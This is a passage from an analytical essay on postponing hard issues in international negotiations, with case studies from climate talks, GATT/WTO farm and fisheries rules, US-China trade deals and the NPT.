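The fund is also small. After severe floods in Nepal and China in August 2026, its board set aside a further $21.6 million for a trial of requests made outside the normal schedule. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, calculated that Nepal's claim of $20 million would cover 0.7 percent of the cost of the floods. At COP31, China, the Philippines and the Arab countries wanted the fund to develop a way to pay quickly after disasters. The EU objected that this would be "micro-managing" the board, and the chairs removed the explicit reference to the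 idea.

### Carbon-market rules

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets one country pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own pledge. In 2015 governments left most of the detailed rules for later. The hardest problem was double counting. Suppose one country cuts 100 tonnes and sells the cut to another. If both count it, they will report cuts of 200 tonnes when emissions have fallen by only 100. To prevent this, the seller has to add 100 tonnes back to its reported emissions.

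Brazil resisted this adjustment for some credits from a new market run by the UN. Brazil, India and China also wanted to keep using unsold credits from Kyoto's market, which would have let buyers meet new pledges with past emission cuts. Talks in Madrid in 2019 ended without agreement on these rules. In Glasgow in 2021, sellers accepted the adjustment for credits that count towards a pledge, and their opponents accepted old credits from projects registered since 2013. Governments finished most of the remaining rules in Baku in 2024.

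This issue was settled much faster than the others, probably because few countries gained from delay. Nobody could sell credits through the new UN market until the rules existed. Old credits were losing value, so their sellers, like the superpowers with their ageing chemical weapons, had little to protect by holding out. Countries could make bilateral deals in the meantime, as Switzerland and Peru did in 2020, which reduced the pressure to agree. At COP31, governments adopted further decisions on Article 6 while their main political text was failing, according to *COP31 After the Breakdown* (2026), a post on the blog Erkan's Field Diary that cites the UN's list of outcomes.

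### COP31 and the return of fossil fuels

COP31 ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, two days late. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, governments agreed on 36 agenda items but not on the Antalya Pact, which was meant to be the conference's main political statement.

The main cause was fossil fuels, a subject that the previous conference had left out. In 2023 governments had called for a transition away from them. At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, governments could not agree on how to follow up, so the Brazilian presidency said it would write its own roadmap, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records. A year later the EU and some vulnerable countries wanted the roadmap in the pact, but the Arab countries and many other developing countries refused. The final text contained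 no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries, including the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Panama, then rejected it.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. They were writing for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, and their account of the closed meetings relies on unnamed sources. Whoever was to blame, the dispute over fossil fuels returned as a crisis within a year and destroyed the pact, but it left the Paris Agreement and most of the conference's other work intact.

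Panama had warned that it would object to any decision that did not open a path to majority voting, but a vote might not have produced the result it wanted. The EU reportedly claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap, close to two-thirds of the nearly 200 parties. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries that did not support it. If they are right, the EU would have lost even a simple majority vote, and a majority might have passed the weak pact over the island states' objections. The consensus rule had helped oil exporters for thirty years, but in Antalya it probably also helped the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu.

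Kemp predicted in 2014 that governments would probably need a crisis before they gave up consensus. The first response to the collapse of the COP31 talks was modest. On 3 December the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced that his staff would advise host governments more closely and do more diplomacy between summits, but the reforms leave consensus in place (*UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks*, The Straits Times, 2026). Governments also failed to agree on a separate agenda item about how they make decisions, so it moves automatically to next year's agenda under draft rule 16, which they apply but have never adopted.

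### Did postponement lock in the division between rich and poor?

Critics of the Berlin Mandate argue that it made a temporary difference between countries permanent. The convention lists the rich countries by name in an annex, based mostly on 1992 membership in the OECD, a club of wealthy economies. It has no rule for adding countries as they grow richer. South Korea stayed off the list even after it joined the OECD in 1996. Singapore and Qatar also stayed off, although both became richer per person than most listed countries. Exempt countries negotiated as a bloc to defend the exemption, and some earned money from it by selling credits. Such changes in interests and rules cause entrenchment.

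Defenders reply that developing countries would not have agreed to talks on any other terms. The evidence from 1995 supports them. India's backing depended on the exemption, and without India and its allies the oil exporters would have been much harder to isolate. Large developing countries still refused binding limits in 2009, when they were much richer. So q in the earlier formula, the chance of getting binding limits for everyone in 1995, was close to zero.

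The exemption may not have had to be open-ended. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and similar chemicals per person got ten extra years to comply. From 1990 a fund paid their additional costs, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. This exemption had a measurable threshold and an end date. A similar offer on climate would have cost rich countries far more, because coal and oil are much harder to replace than CFCs. Developing countries might well have refused whatever rich countries were willing to pay. But at Berlin, rich countries accepted the exemption without getting even a threshold.

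The exemption also explains less of the American opposition than the 95–0 vote suggests. The same resolution opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, and President Trump has twice taken the country out of the Paris Agreement, which covers China and India. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, attributes much of the difference between the two protocols to how the United States saw its own interests. It expected large benefits at low cost from the ozone agreement. If Sunstein is right, a climate protocol with limits for developing countries might still have failed in the Senate.

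Postponement therefore probably hardened a division that already existed. The division has since weakened on some subjects. In Antalya, for example, Panama and several island states sided with the EU against other developing countries over fossil fuels. But governments still mostly divide over money as they did in the 1990s. In the talks on the loss and damage fund, the EU, Canada, the UK and New Zealand opposed giving the fund's board further guidance, while developing countries pressed for it.

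## What happens to leverage once the easier part is signed

When rich countries accepted an open-ended exemption at Berlin, they gave up something they might later have traded for commitments from fast-growing economies. The payoff model showed how signing the easier part of a bargain can use up leverage, meaning whatever a party can still withhold. Suppose country A wants to sell cars in country B, and B wants A to stop protecting its own farmers. If they sign a deal on cars first, B has given away what it could have traded for farm reform, unless it can take the access back. Politics within A can add to the loss. A's carmakers might have pressed their government to give up some farm protection to get the deal, but once they have it they lose interest, and the farm lobby faces less opposition.

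Something similar happened to farm trade after the Second World War.

### How farm trade escaped the rules

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries signed in 1947, covered farm goods but made large exceptions for them. For example, it banned most import quotas but allowed them on farm products if a government limited its own farmers' output.

Even this was too strict for the United States. A 1935 law required the president to restrict imports that would undermine American farm support programmes, according to the trade bulletin SUNS (1988). These restrictions conflicted with the GATT, so in March 1955 the other members gave the United States a waiver with no end date.

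The United States had to report on the waiver every year, but the waiver stayed in place. After the twenty-fifth report, several members of a GATT working party complained that the United States had not indicated any steps to end it. The American representative told a GATT meeting in 1983 that the restrictions by then applied to only four commodities, and that his country could not solve farm surpluses alone. In 1988, members objected that the waiver was helping to maintain surpluses, which the United States then exported with subsidies (GATT, 1988). The European Community had its own barriers, including import charges that rose whenever world prices fell.

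Rounds of GATT talks cut rich countries' average industrial tariffs from more than 20 percent in 1947 to about 5 percent after the Tokyo Round of 1973–79. In the 1960s the United States said it would not accept a deal on industrial goods without one on farm goods, but it settled for very little on farming. In 1977 it agreed to negotiate farm trade separately. The industrial cuts still made these rounds worth signing, but each round left governments with fewer industrial concessions to offer for access to protected food markets.

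### Tying farms to services and patents

*Single Undertaking A Strait Jacket Or Variable Geometry* describes how governments launched the Uruguay Round in 1986 with an agenda that extended beyond goods. It also describes the rule they adopted, called the single undertaking, under which members would accept the results as one package. The United States and the European Community wanted rules on services, such as banking, and on intellectual property, such as patents. Many developing countries wanted to sell them more food and clothing. Farm exporters could therefore withhold their agreement to the new rules on services and intellectual property.

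At a meeting of the Uruguay Round of trade talks in Montreal in December 1988, ministers agreed on 11 of 15 subjects, but the United States and the European Community were deadlocked over farm subsidies. Argentina, Brazil and three other Latin American countries used their leverage by refusing to approve the 11 until there was progress on farming. The round was due to end in Brussels two years later, but that meeting also broke down over farm trade. In May 1992 the European Community agreed to lower its guaranteed farm prices and pay farmers directly instead, which made a deal with the United States possible. Governments completed the round in December 1993.

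The package was also hard to refuse. The United States and the European Community planned to leave the old GATT and join the new World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members had to accept nearly all of the agreements. A country that stayed out would have lost its legal right to the lower American and European tariffs.

Rich countries made these promises on farm trade, to carry out over six years:

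| Subject | Promise | Protection that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Import barriers | Convert quotas into tariffs, then cut tariffs by an average of 36 percent | Very high tariffs on some products |
| Domestic subsidies | Cut the total of the most trade-distorting support by 20 percent | Many direct payments to farmers, which were exempt |
| Export subsidies | Cut spending by 36 percent and subsidised volume by 21 percent | The rest of the subsidies |

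The American waiver ended, but much of the protection survived as tariffs. Governments based these tariffs on the gap between domestic and world prices in 1986–88, when it was unusually wide. They could also meet the required average cut by making large percentage cuts to tariffs that were already low. The United States replaced its peanut quota with a tariff that was still about 164 percent for peanuts in the shell after the final cut, though a limited amount could enter at a lower tariff. Across rich countries, farm support fell only from about 37 percent of farmers' receipts in 1986–88 to about 30 percent in the early 2000s.

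American producers also looked for other protection. McNiel's *United States' Agricultural Protectionism After the Uruguay Round* gives the example of wheat gluten. Imports had risen 162 percent since 1993, and in January 1997 the industry petitioned the government under Section 301, an American law that allows retaliation against unfair foreign trade practices.

Linkage probably helped bring farm trade under the rules. Europe's farm policy was also expensive and produced embarrassing surpluses, which gave its governments another reason to reform it. But those problems had existed for years, and earlier rounds with less at stake had achieved little. The threat of losing the whole package gave European manufacturers and service companies a reason to want farm reform.

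But the Uruguay Round was also a partial deal. Developing countries accepted lasting rules on intellectual property, while rich countries kept much of their farm protection and left further cuts to talks scheduled for 2000. When those talks began, developing countries could not offer the same intellectual property rules again.

### Why one of four "Singapore issues" survived

In 2001, the farm talks became part of the Doha Round, a new package of WTO negotiations. In return for more farm concessions, the European Union pressed for rules on investment, competition policy, government procurement and trade facilitation, which means making customs procedures faster and simpler. These four subjects were known as the Singapore issues, after the 1996 conference that put them on the WTO's agenda.

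Many developing countries objected. Africa Renewal's *New WTO proposals stir controversy* explains that industrial countries had favoured local companies and directed investment when they were developing, and that the proposed rules would have denied poorer countries many of the same tools. The dispute contributed to the collapse of the 2003 Cancún conference. The round's mandate required "explicit consensus" at the conference before negotiations on the four issues could begin, and members did not reach it, according to the WTO.

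Third World Network, which opposed the new rules, reports that an alliance of 90 developing countries rejected talks even on trade facilitation. After Cancún, the EU tried to revive issues it had offered to drop. The chair of the WTO's General Council suggested shelving investment and competition but negotiating on procurement and trade facilitation. *Africans Ask WTO To Drop 3 of Singapore Issues* (Sen, 2004) reports that African countries proposed a narrower compromise in mid-2004, which would drop procurement too but continue discussions on trade facilitation with a view to a possible agreement. On 1 August members agreed to negotiate on trade facilitation alone. Their decision ruled out work towards negotiations on the other three issues for the rest of the Doha Round, according to Centre for WTO Studies' *Singapore Issues*.

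Chronicle India's *New Issues at Trade Negotiations* notes that members concluded the Trade Facilitation Agreement in Bali in 2013. The agreement took effect in 2017. It was easier to accept because a country that clears goods faster at its own border helps its own traders, whatever other countries do. Developing countries could also choose when to carry out many of the provisions and make some conditional on receiving help. Rules on investment or procurement would have restricted policies that their governments wanted to keep.

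The three dropped issues have not produced agreements that bind all WTO members. Investment came back as a much weaker proposed agreement to simplify procedures for investors. More than 120 members supported it, but India blocked its addition to the WTO's rules in 2024. This outcome is a success for the governments that opposed rules on these subjects. The EU may also have lost less leverage than it expected by dropping the issues, because it was willing in 2004 to discuss ending its farm export subsidies anyway.

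All four issues entered the same negotiation at the same time, which makes this a better comparison than most. But members kept the issue they disliked least, so its success doesn't show what would have happened to the other three.

### When the package blocked everything

The Doha Round is the best evidence against insisting on a single package. In July 2008 ministers met in Geneva to resolve 20 topics. They were close to agreement on 18 when the talks broke down over the nineteenth, how easily developing countries could raise tariffs if farm imports surged. They never reached the last topic, cotton. Because members had tied all the topics together, they could not bring the other provisional agreements into force.

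The package failed partly because refusing it was safer than it had been in 1993. If the Doha Round collapsed, every member would keep its existing rights under the WTO, and nobody was threatening to leave and start a new organisation. China had joined in 2001, and together with India and Brazil it could resist a deal that the United States and the European Union wanted. Companies unhappy with the delay could lobby for bilateral trade agreements instead. Linking issues gives a government leverage only if the other side wants something in the package more than it fears the concession, and by 2008 too few governments wanted anything in the Doha package that much.

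Earlier packages may have worked partly because governments did not follow the rule too strictly. According to a G20 discussion paper (2015), trade rounds were indivisible in principle but less so in practice. The agricultural economist Matthews argued that by 2013 the Doha Round had no realistic prospect of ending in a single deal, but that abandoning it would not help to free farm trade.

Members instead began to finish parts of it separately. In Bali they combined trade facilitation with a temporary promise not to bring legal challenges against developing countries' public food stocks, and planned to agree on a permanent solution by 2017. In July 2014 India, which buys large amounts of grain from its farmers for these stocks, refused to approve the final legal step for the Trade Facilitation Agreement. It feared that rich countries would have little reason to settle the food question once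 they had what they wanted.

India's tactic partly worked. That November, members agreed that the promise would last until they found a permanent solution, and India let the customs agreement go ahead. Members then missed the 2017 deadline for a permanent solution. India had used its leverage to get a safer interim arrangement, but not a settlement.

In Nairobi in 2015, members agreed to end farm export subsidies but could not agree to continue the Doha Round. The trade scholar Wilkinson sees Nairobi as the end of a long contest over how to make trade rules. In his view, the single undertaking had stopped working for industrialised countries, and the new approach suited them better because it was faster. Splitting the package did produce agreements that members had failed to get for years. The cost fell mainly on countries that wanted deep cuts in domestic farm subsidies, since they could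 no longer hold up other agreements as easily to get them. (Members later negotiated on fishing subsidies separately as well.)

### Phase One without a Phase Two

In 2018, the United States used tariffs to gain leverage over China. An investigation under Section 301 had concluded that China forced foreign companies to hand over technology and supported the theft of trade secrets. Washington also wanted China to change its subsidies and support for state-owned companies. It imposed tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese goods, and China retaliated against $110 billion of American trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026).

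The two governments signed the Phase One agreement in January 2020. China promised to strengthen intellectual property protection, stop forcing companies to transfer technology, open its financial sector further and buy at least $200 billion more in American exports over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The two sides left subsidies and state firms for later. FreightWaves' *USTR faults China for continued WTO obligation shortfalls* reports that the office of the US trade representative (USTR) said it was ready to discuss them, along with excess industrial capacity, in a Phase Two agreement.

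Those talks never produced a deal. Even before the pandemic, few trade experts in Washington had expected results by the November 2020 election, according to The Jakarta Post's *Trump says he is not interested in trade talks with China* (2020). On 10 July President Trump said he was not thinking about a second phase because the relationship had been "severely damaged" (Transport Topics' *Trump Says Phase 2 China Trade Deal Unlikely at This Point*).

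China's purchases also fell short. Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, calculated that China bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion in goods and services it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021, or 57 percent. This was $13.6 billion less than it would have bought by staying at 2017 levels.

| American exports | Share of China's commitment met |
|---|---|
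| Farm goods | 83% |
| All manufactured goods | 59% |
| Cars | 39% |
| Aircraft, engines and parts | 18% |
| Services | 52% |
| Energy | 37% |

The pandemic explains much of the shortfall in services, because tourism and business travel fell by 90 percent in 2020. It explains less of the shortfall in goods, because China's total goods imports were flat in 2020 and rose by 31 percent in 2021. Chinese buyers were still spending, but too little of that money went to American exporters.

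Tariffs had already damaged some of this trade. Carmakers such as Tesla and BMW had moved production for Chinese customers out of the United States after China retaliated in 2018, and sales did not recover when China lifted its tariffs on cars. China kept many other retaliatory tariffs, which discouraged private companies from buying American goods. Boeing's problems were largely separate from the tariffs. Two crashes had grounded its 737 MAX, and China cancelled orders in 2020.

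Some of the targets were also unrealistic. American energy companies reportedly told the Trump administration in January 2020 that they could not produce enough to meet the energy targets. Chinese policy may also have reduced purchases. The Congressional Research Service points to Beijing's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy, and the Biden administration complained that Beijing was holding back aircraft orders. Bown sees some bad faith on both sides, since both signed a deal that was problematic from the start. The evidence shows that the pandemic was not the only reason for the shortfall, but it doesn't show that Beijing planned to break its promise.

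### Did Washington give its leverage away?

Critics argue that the purchases let Beijing avoid harder reforms, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hass and Denmark (2020) say in *More pain than gain* that the final terms largely resembled what Beijing had offered from the start. They describe the purchase promise as an IOU that Trump accepted as a victory. In 2022, the Biden administration's USTR concluded that the deal "did not meaningfully address the more fundamental concerns" about China's state-led policies, as the farm broadcasters' association NAFB reported.

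But Washington kept most of its tariffs. According to USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), the United States indefinitely suspended one planned tariff of 15 percent and cut another from 15 to 7.5 percent. It kept 25 percent tariffs on goods that had been worth about $250 billion a year. The agreement also allowed either side to retaliate if they could not resolve a dispute within 90 days. So the United States still had plenty to offer in a second phase, unlike governments that had permanently lowered their industrial tariffs under the GATT.

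Washington may also have lost leverage because Trump wanted to protect the deal. Hass and Denmark argue that this made him reluctant to criticise Beijing over Hong Kong and other subjects before the signing and for several weeks afterwards. A government that presents a partial agreement as a great success gives the other side something to threaten. This explanation works less well after spring 2020, when Trump turned against Beijing over the pandemic and still got no agreement on subsidies.

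A simpler explanation is that the tariffs were never enough to secure such an agreement. In May 2019 the Trump administration raised tariffs, saying China had retreated from commitments made in the negotiations. The tariffs also hurt American companies and consumers, which made threats to keep them less convincing. President Biden kept most of the tariffs and raised some in 2024, including those on electric vehicles, but China continued to subsidise its industries. Washington probably had little chance of getting the whole package in 2020, so Phase One may not have prevented a wider deal, though it did little to bring one closer.

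### The omitted issues in the 2026 truce

In October 2025 the Trump administration opened an investigation into whether China had broken its Phase One promises. USTR put the shortfall in purchases at more than $217 billion. The two governments then negotiated a truce, which they have extended until 10 January 2027. In 2026 they also set up a Board of Trade to reduce tariffs.

In September the two governments published lists of the non-strategic goods covered by their proposed tariff cuts. According to Rhodium Group's *All Fun and Games?* (2026), Beijing left out soybeans, crude oil and propane, all major American exports, and so kept "important bargaining chips". The lists also omit semiconductors and aircraft parts, which Washington restricts. This time both governments have signed an easier deal while holding back some of what the other wants most. The deal is smaller as a result, and more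 than half of the products on China's list are goods it did not import from the United States in 2025.

Farm trade, which blocked GATT negotiations for decades, is now one of the easier subjects. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said that starting with something relatively easy could build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he praised the Board of Trade for bringing "greater balance" to the relationship (Renshaw and Singh, 2026, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*).

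Disputes over subsidies and state firms remain unsettled. USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) lists both among American complaints. On 25 November, six days after the Shenzhen meeting, USTR (2026) announced that industrial overcapacity in China and 13 other economies burdened American commerce, a finding that allows it to impose tariffs. It proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese imports, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). USTR criticised nine kinds of Chinese practice, including non-commercial support for state-owned companies.

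USTR said the rate could rise depending on negotiations, so Washington is again trying to use tariffs as leverage on the issues that Phase One left out. In August, China's commerce ministry called overcapacity a pretext for tariffs, according to China Daily's *China opposes possible US tariffs over so-called 'overcapacity'* (2026). Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, argues that the proposed tariffs will make global overcapacity harder to solve. The tariffs may not end the truce, because Beijing had previously said that additional American duties of around 20 percent were consistent with it, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Econbrowser's *What the Heck Is "Structural Excess Capacity"?* (2026). Beijing's response may therefore depend on how much the new tariff adds to existing duties.

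## Clauses meant to bring a postponed issue back

Phase One set no deadline for a second phase, and it stayed in force when the second phase never came. Negotiators who foresee this problem can add a clause meant to bring the postponed issue back. A review clause commits the parties to return to the issue, with or without a date. A sunset clause ends the agreement on a set date unless the parties meet some condition. The table lists four arrangements, from weakest to strongest.

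| Arrangement | Example | If governments never agree | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to negotiate | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VI | The treaty continues | Countries that gave up nuclear weapons |
| Scheduled talks | WTO Agreement on Agriculture, Article 20 | Existing farm rules continue | Countries that export food cheaply |
| Renewable truce | WTO moratorium on digital duties | Any member may impose duties | Companies that sell digital products abroad |
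| Expiry | WTO fisheries subsidies agreement | The agreement ends | Members that value the agreement |

### A duty to negotiate disarmament

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It lets the five countries that had already tested them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep theirs, with no stated time limit. Article VI addresses the postponed question of disarmament by committing each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and no body decides whether a government has acted in good faith. If the talks fail, the five keep their weapons and the treaty still bars the other parties from acquiring any.

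The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally gave countries without nuclear weapons a way to press for disarmament. Its first term ran for 25 years from 1970, after which the parties had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Indonesia and ten other countries proposed renewable 25-year periods, which would have given them regular chances to demand progress on disarmament. In May 1995 the parties instead extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. In the same package, they called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on banning the production of material for bombs, stronger reviews every five years, and a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

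Negotiators finished the test ban on time, though it has never taken effect. They have barely started negotiating a ban on producing bomb material, and the Middle East zone does not exist. The test ban was the only one of these goals with a deadline, but governments had been negotiating it since 1994, so the deadline may not fully explain why they finished on time. After 1995, countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire.

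They got some help from the International Court of Justice, whose judges unanimously concluded in a 1996 advisory opinion that governments must complete disarmament negotiations, not just hold them. But nobody could enforce the opinion. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only three of the cases went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed those three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. No court has ruled on whether a nuclear power broke Article VI.

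Estimates usually put the world's nuclear warheads at nearly 40,000 in 1968, about 70,000 in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2026. Article VI may have contributed to the reductions, but the end of the Cold War explains their timing better, since arsenals grew for the first 16 years after the article took effect.

The five-yearly reviews have also become less productive. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference in May failed to agree on a final document, the third failure in a row. The main obstacle was a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on and Iran rejected. In 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied, and in 2015 the United States blocked consensus over the proposed Middle East zone. In all three years, a regional dispute prevented agreement at a conference that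 was also supposed to review disarmament.

Agreement in 2026 would not have achieved much on disarmament. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The final version called only for a "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control talks. It would also have set up discussions of the nuclear powers' national reports at the next conference, which many countries thought would make those powers more accountable. After the document failed, the conference's president sought agreement only on strengthening the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next review is in 2031.

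A duty to negotiate can lead to agreement. The one on chemical weapons had no deadline either, and it led to a strong treaty. But by then the superpowers had little use for their chemical stockpiles, whereas the nuclear powers still rely on their nuclear weapons.

### Farm talks with a starting date

The Uruguay Round left rich countries with much of their farm protection, so negotiators wrote the next talks into the Agreement on Agriculture. Article 20 required members to start new negotiations by the end of 1999, one year before the period for carrying out the first cuts ended, but set no date for finishing. The new talks had to take into account, among other things, members' experience with those cuts and what further commitments they needed to make, according to IATP's *Latin America and the Caribbean in the Face of the Furthering Process*.

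The farm talks began on schedule in early 2000 because members had already agreed to hold them, even though a conference in Seattle had failed to launch a new trade round in December 1999. In 2001 the talks became part of the Doha Round, which members planned to finish by 1 January 2005, as the WTO's *The current negotiations* explains. Article 20 also kept the talks going after members began to disagree about whether the Doha Round still existed.

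But keeping the talks going has not led to much agreement. Members ended farm export subsidies in 2015, but Trade β Blog's *UPDATES* (2025), a running timeline of the talks, records that the last three ministerial conferences produced nothing on agriculture. In July 2026 delegates almost entirely repeated what they had been saying for years. In October they repeated their positions again, after beginning with a review of the talks' history because so few of them remembered it.

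Members that protect their farmers lose little under Article 20 when talks stall, because the existing rules continue. Another article of the same agreement did threaten them with a loss, because it shielded many farm subsidies from legal challenge for only nine years, until the end of 2003. Some lawyers expected many cases after that, which would push the United States and Europe towards a new deal. But few cases followed, and Brazil had already begun its successful case against American cotton subsidies in 2002, before the shield expired. A threat of litigation puts pressure on the governments that lose little from delay, but only if other governments are willing to sue.

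The dispute over public food stocks shows what can happen when negotiators remove such a threat. In 2013, members set a 2017 deadline for agreeing on a permanent rule about these stocks. India then got them to extend their promise not to challenge the stocks until they agreed on that rule, so nobody would lose much by missing the deadline.

India became the first country to rely on the promise in 2020, after its support for rice farmers exceeded the normal limit. It still wants a permanent rule, partly because the promise covers only programmes that existed in 2013 and comes with reporting duties. Its opponents have less reason to hurry. As in Australia after federation, the interim arrangement has prevented most of the harm that delay might have caused, which also makes it easier to keep delaying.

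### A truce that needed regular renewal

In 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and streamed films. The promise was temporary, and members renewed it regularly without ever settling whether to make it permanent or exactly what it covered. In 2024 they agreed that it would end by 31 March 2026 unless they renewed it again.

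Inaction on a truce like this hurts the side that likes the current arrangement. Governments that wanted duty-free digital trade had to negotiate again and offer something for each extension. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States first sought a permanent extension, while Brazil would accept only about two years, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). The United States later moved to a compromise. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) states that 164 members agreed to an extension until the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked it.

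The United States had also included a second truce in the package, a promise members had been renewing not to bring certain complaints about intellectual property. It considered that promise harmful but offered to extend both truces for the same length of time, according to USTR. Pairing truces gives each side something to lose, but it wasn't enough here.

Brazil, a major farm exporter, cited the lack of progress on agriculture when it refused a four-year extension of the digital truce, according to Basis Point Insight's *WTO's MC14 Ends in Deadlock, Exposes Deep Fault Lines*. It had little leverage under Article 20, so it used the truce's deadline instead. This hasn't worked so far, as the truce lapsed and the farm talks are still deadlocked.

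Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026) reports that Turkey dropped its objection in May but Brazil did not. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the truce remained lapsed after the October meeting of the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences.

The lapse put less pressure on governments than one might expect, because it allows members to charge duties but doesn't require them to, and a government that wants to tax downloads at the border must first work out how. Supporters of duty-free trade also began to protect themselves in smaller groups. In May, 19 countries promised not to impose the duties, which the business group ICC (2026) called a "welcome sticking plaster". Another 67 participants have their own agreement on electronic commerce, although other members have blocked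 its recognition as a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). As such promises cover more trade, Brazil can get less in return for agreeing to a new truce.

For almost three decades, the truce regularly brought governments back, but they mostly decided how long to extend it and left the underlying question of digital duties for the next conference.

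### A fisheries agreement with an expiry date

The WTO's fisheries agreement is the most forceful of the four examples, because members could lose the whole agreement. Governments had been negotiating over fishing subsidies since 2001. The hardest question was what to do about subsidies, such as cheap fuel and grants for building vessels, that lead to more fishing boats than the fish stocks can support. In 2022 ministers removed the draft article on these subsidies to get consensus on the rest.

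The resulting agreement bans subsidies for illegal fishing, for most fishing of overfished stocks, and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional organisation manages. Article 12 sets a deadline for the rules that members postponed. If they have not adopted these "comprehensive disciplines" within four years of the agreement's entry into force, the agreement ends immediately "unless otherwise decided by the General Council" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, 2023). The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, so the deadline is September 2029. In *Reeling Towards Termination* (2025), the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, calls the clause unprecedented in WTO law.

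According to USTR's *Fact Sheet*, the clause was meant to maintain momentum, but there was little in its first year. In September 2025, two weeks after the agreement took effect, the United States refused to treat the existing draft on overcapacity as a basis for further talks. Members did not resume discussions until autumn 2026, and those meetings were mainly for exchanging ideas before formal talks restart in 2027, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026).

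Many of the disputes are about who must follow the stricter rules. Some members would apply them to fleets that take 2 percent of the world's catch in distant waters, and others would set the threshold at 4 percent. Members also disagree about whether to exempt developing countries with less than 0.8 percent of the global catch. In March 2026 ministers promised to finish by mid-2028, but Mongabay's *Talks to reduce funding for overfishing remain stalled at WTO meeting* (2026) quotes an observer who calls the prospects "dim". It is too early to say the clause has failed, because negotiators often leave concessions until just before a deadline.

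### Would members really let it expire?

Suppose a government values the existing agreement at 5 and would lose 3 under the new rules. It should accept the new rules only if it thinks the chance of the agreement expiring otherwise is above 60 percent. If every member values the agreement, each can expect the General Council to extend it, so the chance of expiry looks close to zero and no member has a reason to concede.

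But an extension requires consensus, so a single member could block it. The threat is credible only if some member that wants rules on overcapacity would rather let the existing agreement end than extend it without them. Such members may exist, since many developing countries thought the 2022 deal favoured large industrial fleets, and the South Centre argues that no deal may sometimes be fairer than an unbalanced one.

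The threat of expiry also has to hurt the governments that oppose the new rules, and here the clause looks weak, because expiry would mostly hurt governments that joined the agreement. Indonesia, the world's second-largest fishing nation, argues that the talks on overcapacity violate the law of the sea. It has not ratified the 2022 agreement, so it is not bound by it and would lose little if it expired. By November 2026, 42 members, with almost a fifth of the global sea catch, had not ratified.

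Members could also save the agreement by adopting weak rules, or rules that never take effect. The negotiating mandate called for "comprehensive and effective" rules, but Article 12 requires only comprehensive ones. As the South Centre points out, members only need to adopt the new rules by 2029, not ratify them. In July 2025 one member proposed separating the two parts so that the existing agreement could survive if the deadlock continued, but many members thought this could wait.

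Meanwhile, the existing agreement has started to work. In October 2026 members held their first review of governments' notifications under it, 34 in all, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). The expiry date may discourage further investment in the agreement. Developing countries have an exemption for most subsidies in their own waters until September 2027, so the full rules might apply to them for only two years. The first general review of how well the agreement works is due in 2030, a year after it could end.

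That risk is worth taking if the clause improves the chance of a full settlement enough to offset it. In the earlier example, the partial deal was worth 10 and a later settlement of the contested issue was worth 24 after discounting. An expiry clause that raised the chance of settlement by ten percentage points would add 2.4, so it would be worth including if it added less than a 24 percent risk of losing the partial deal. For fisheries, nobody knows how much the clause raises the chance of settlement or the risk of losing the partial deal.

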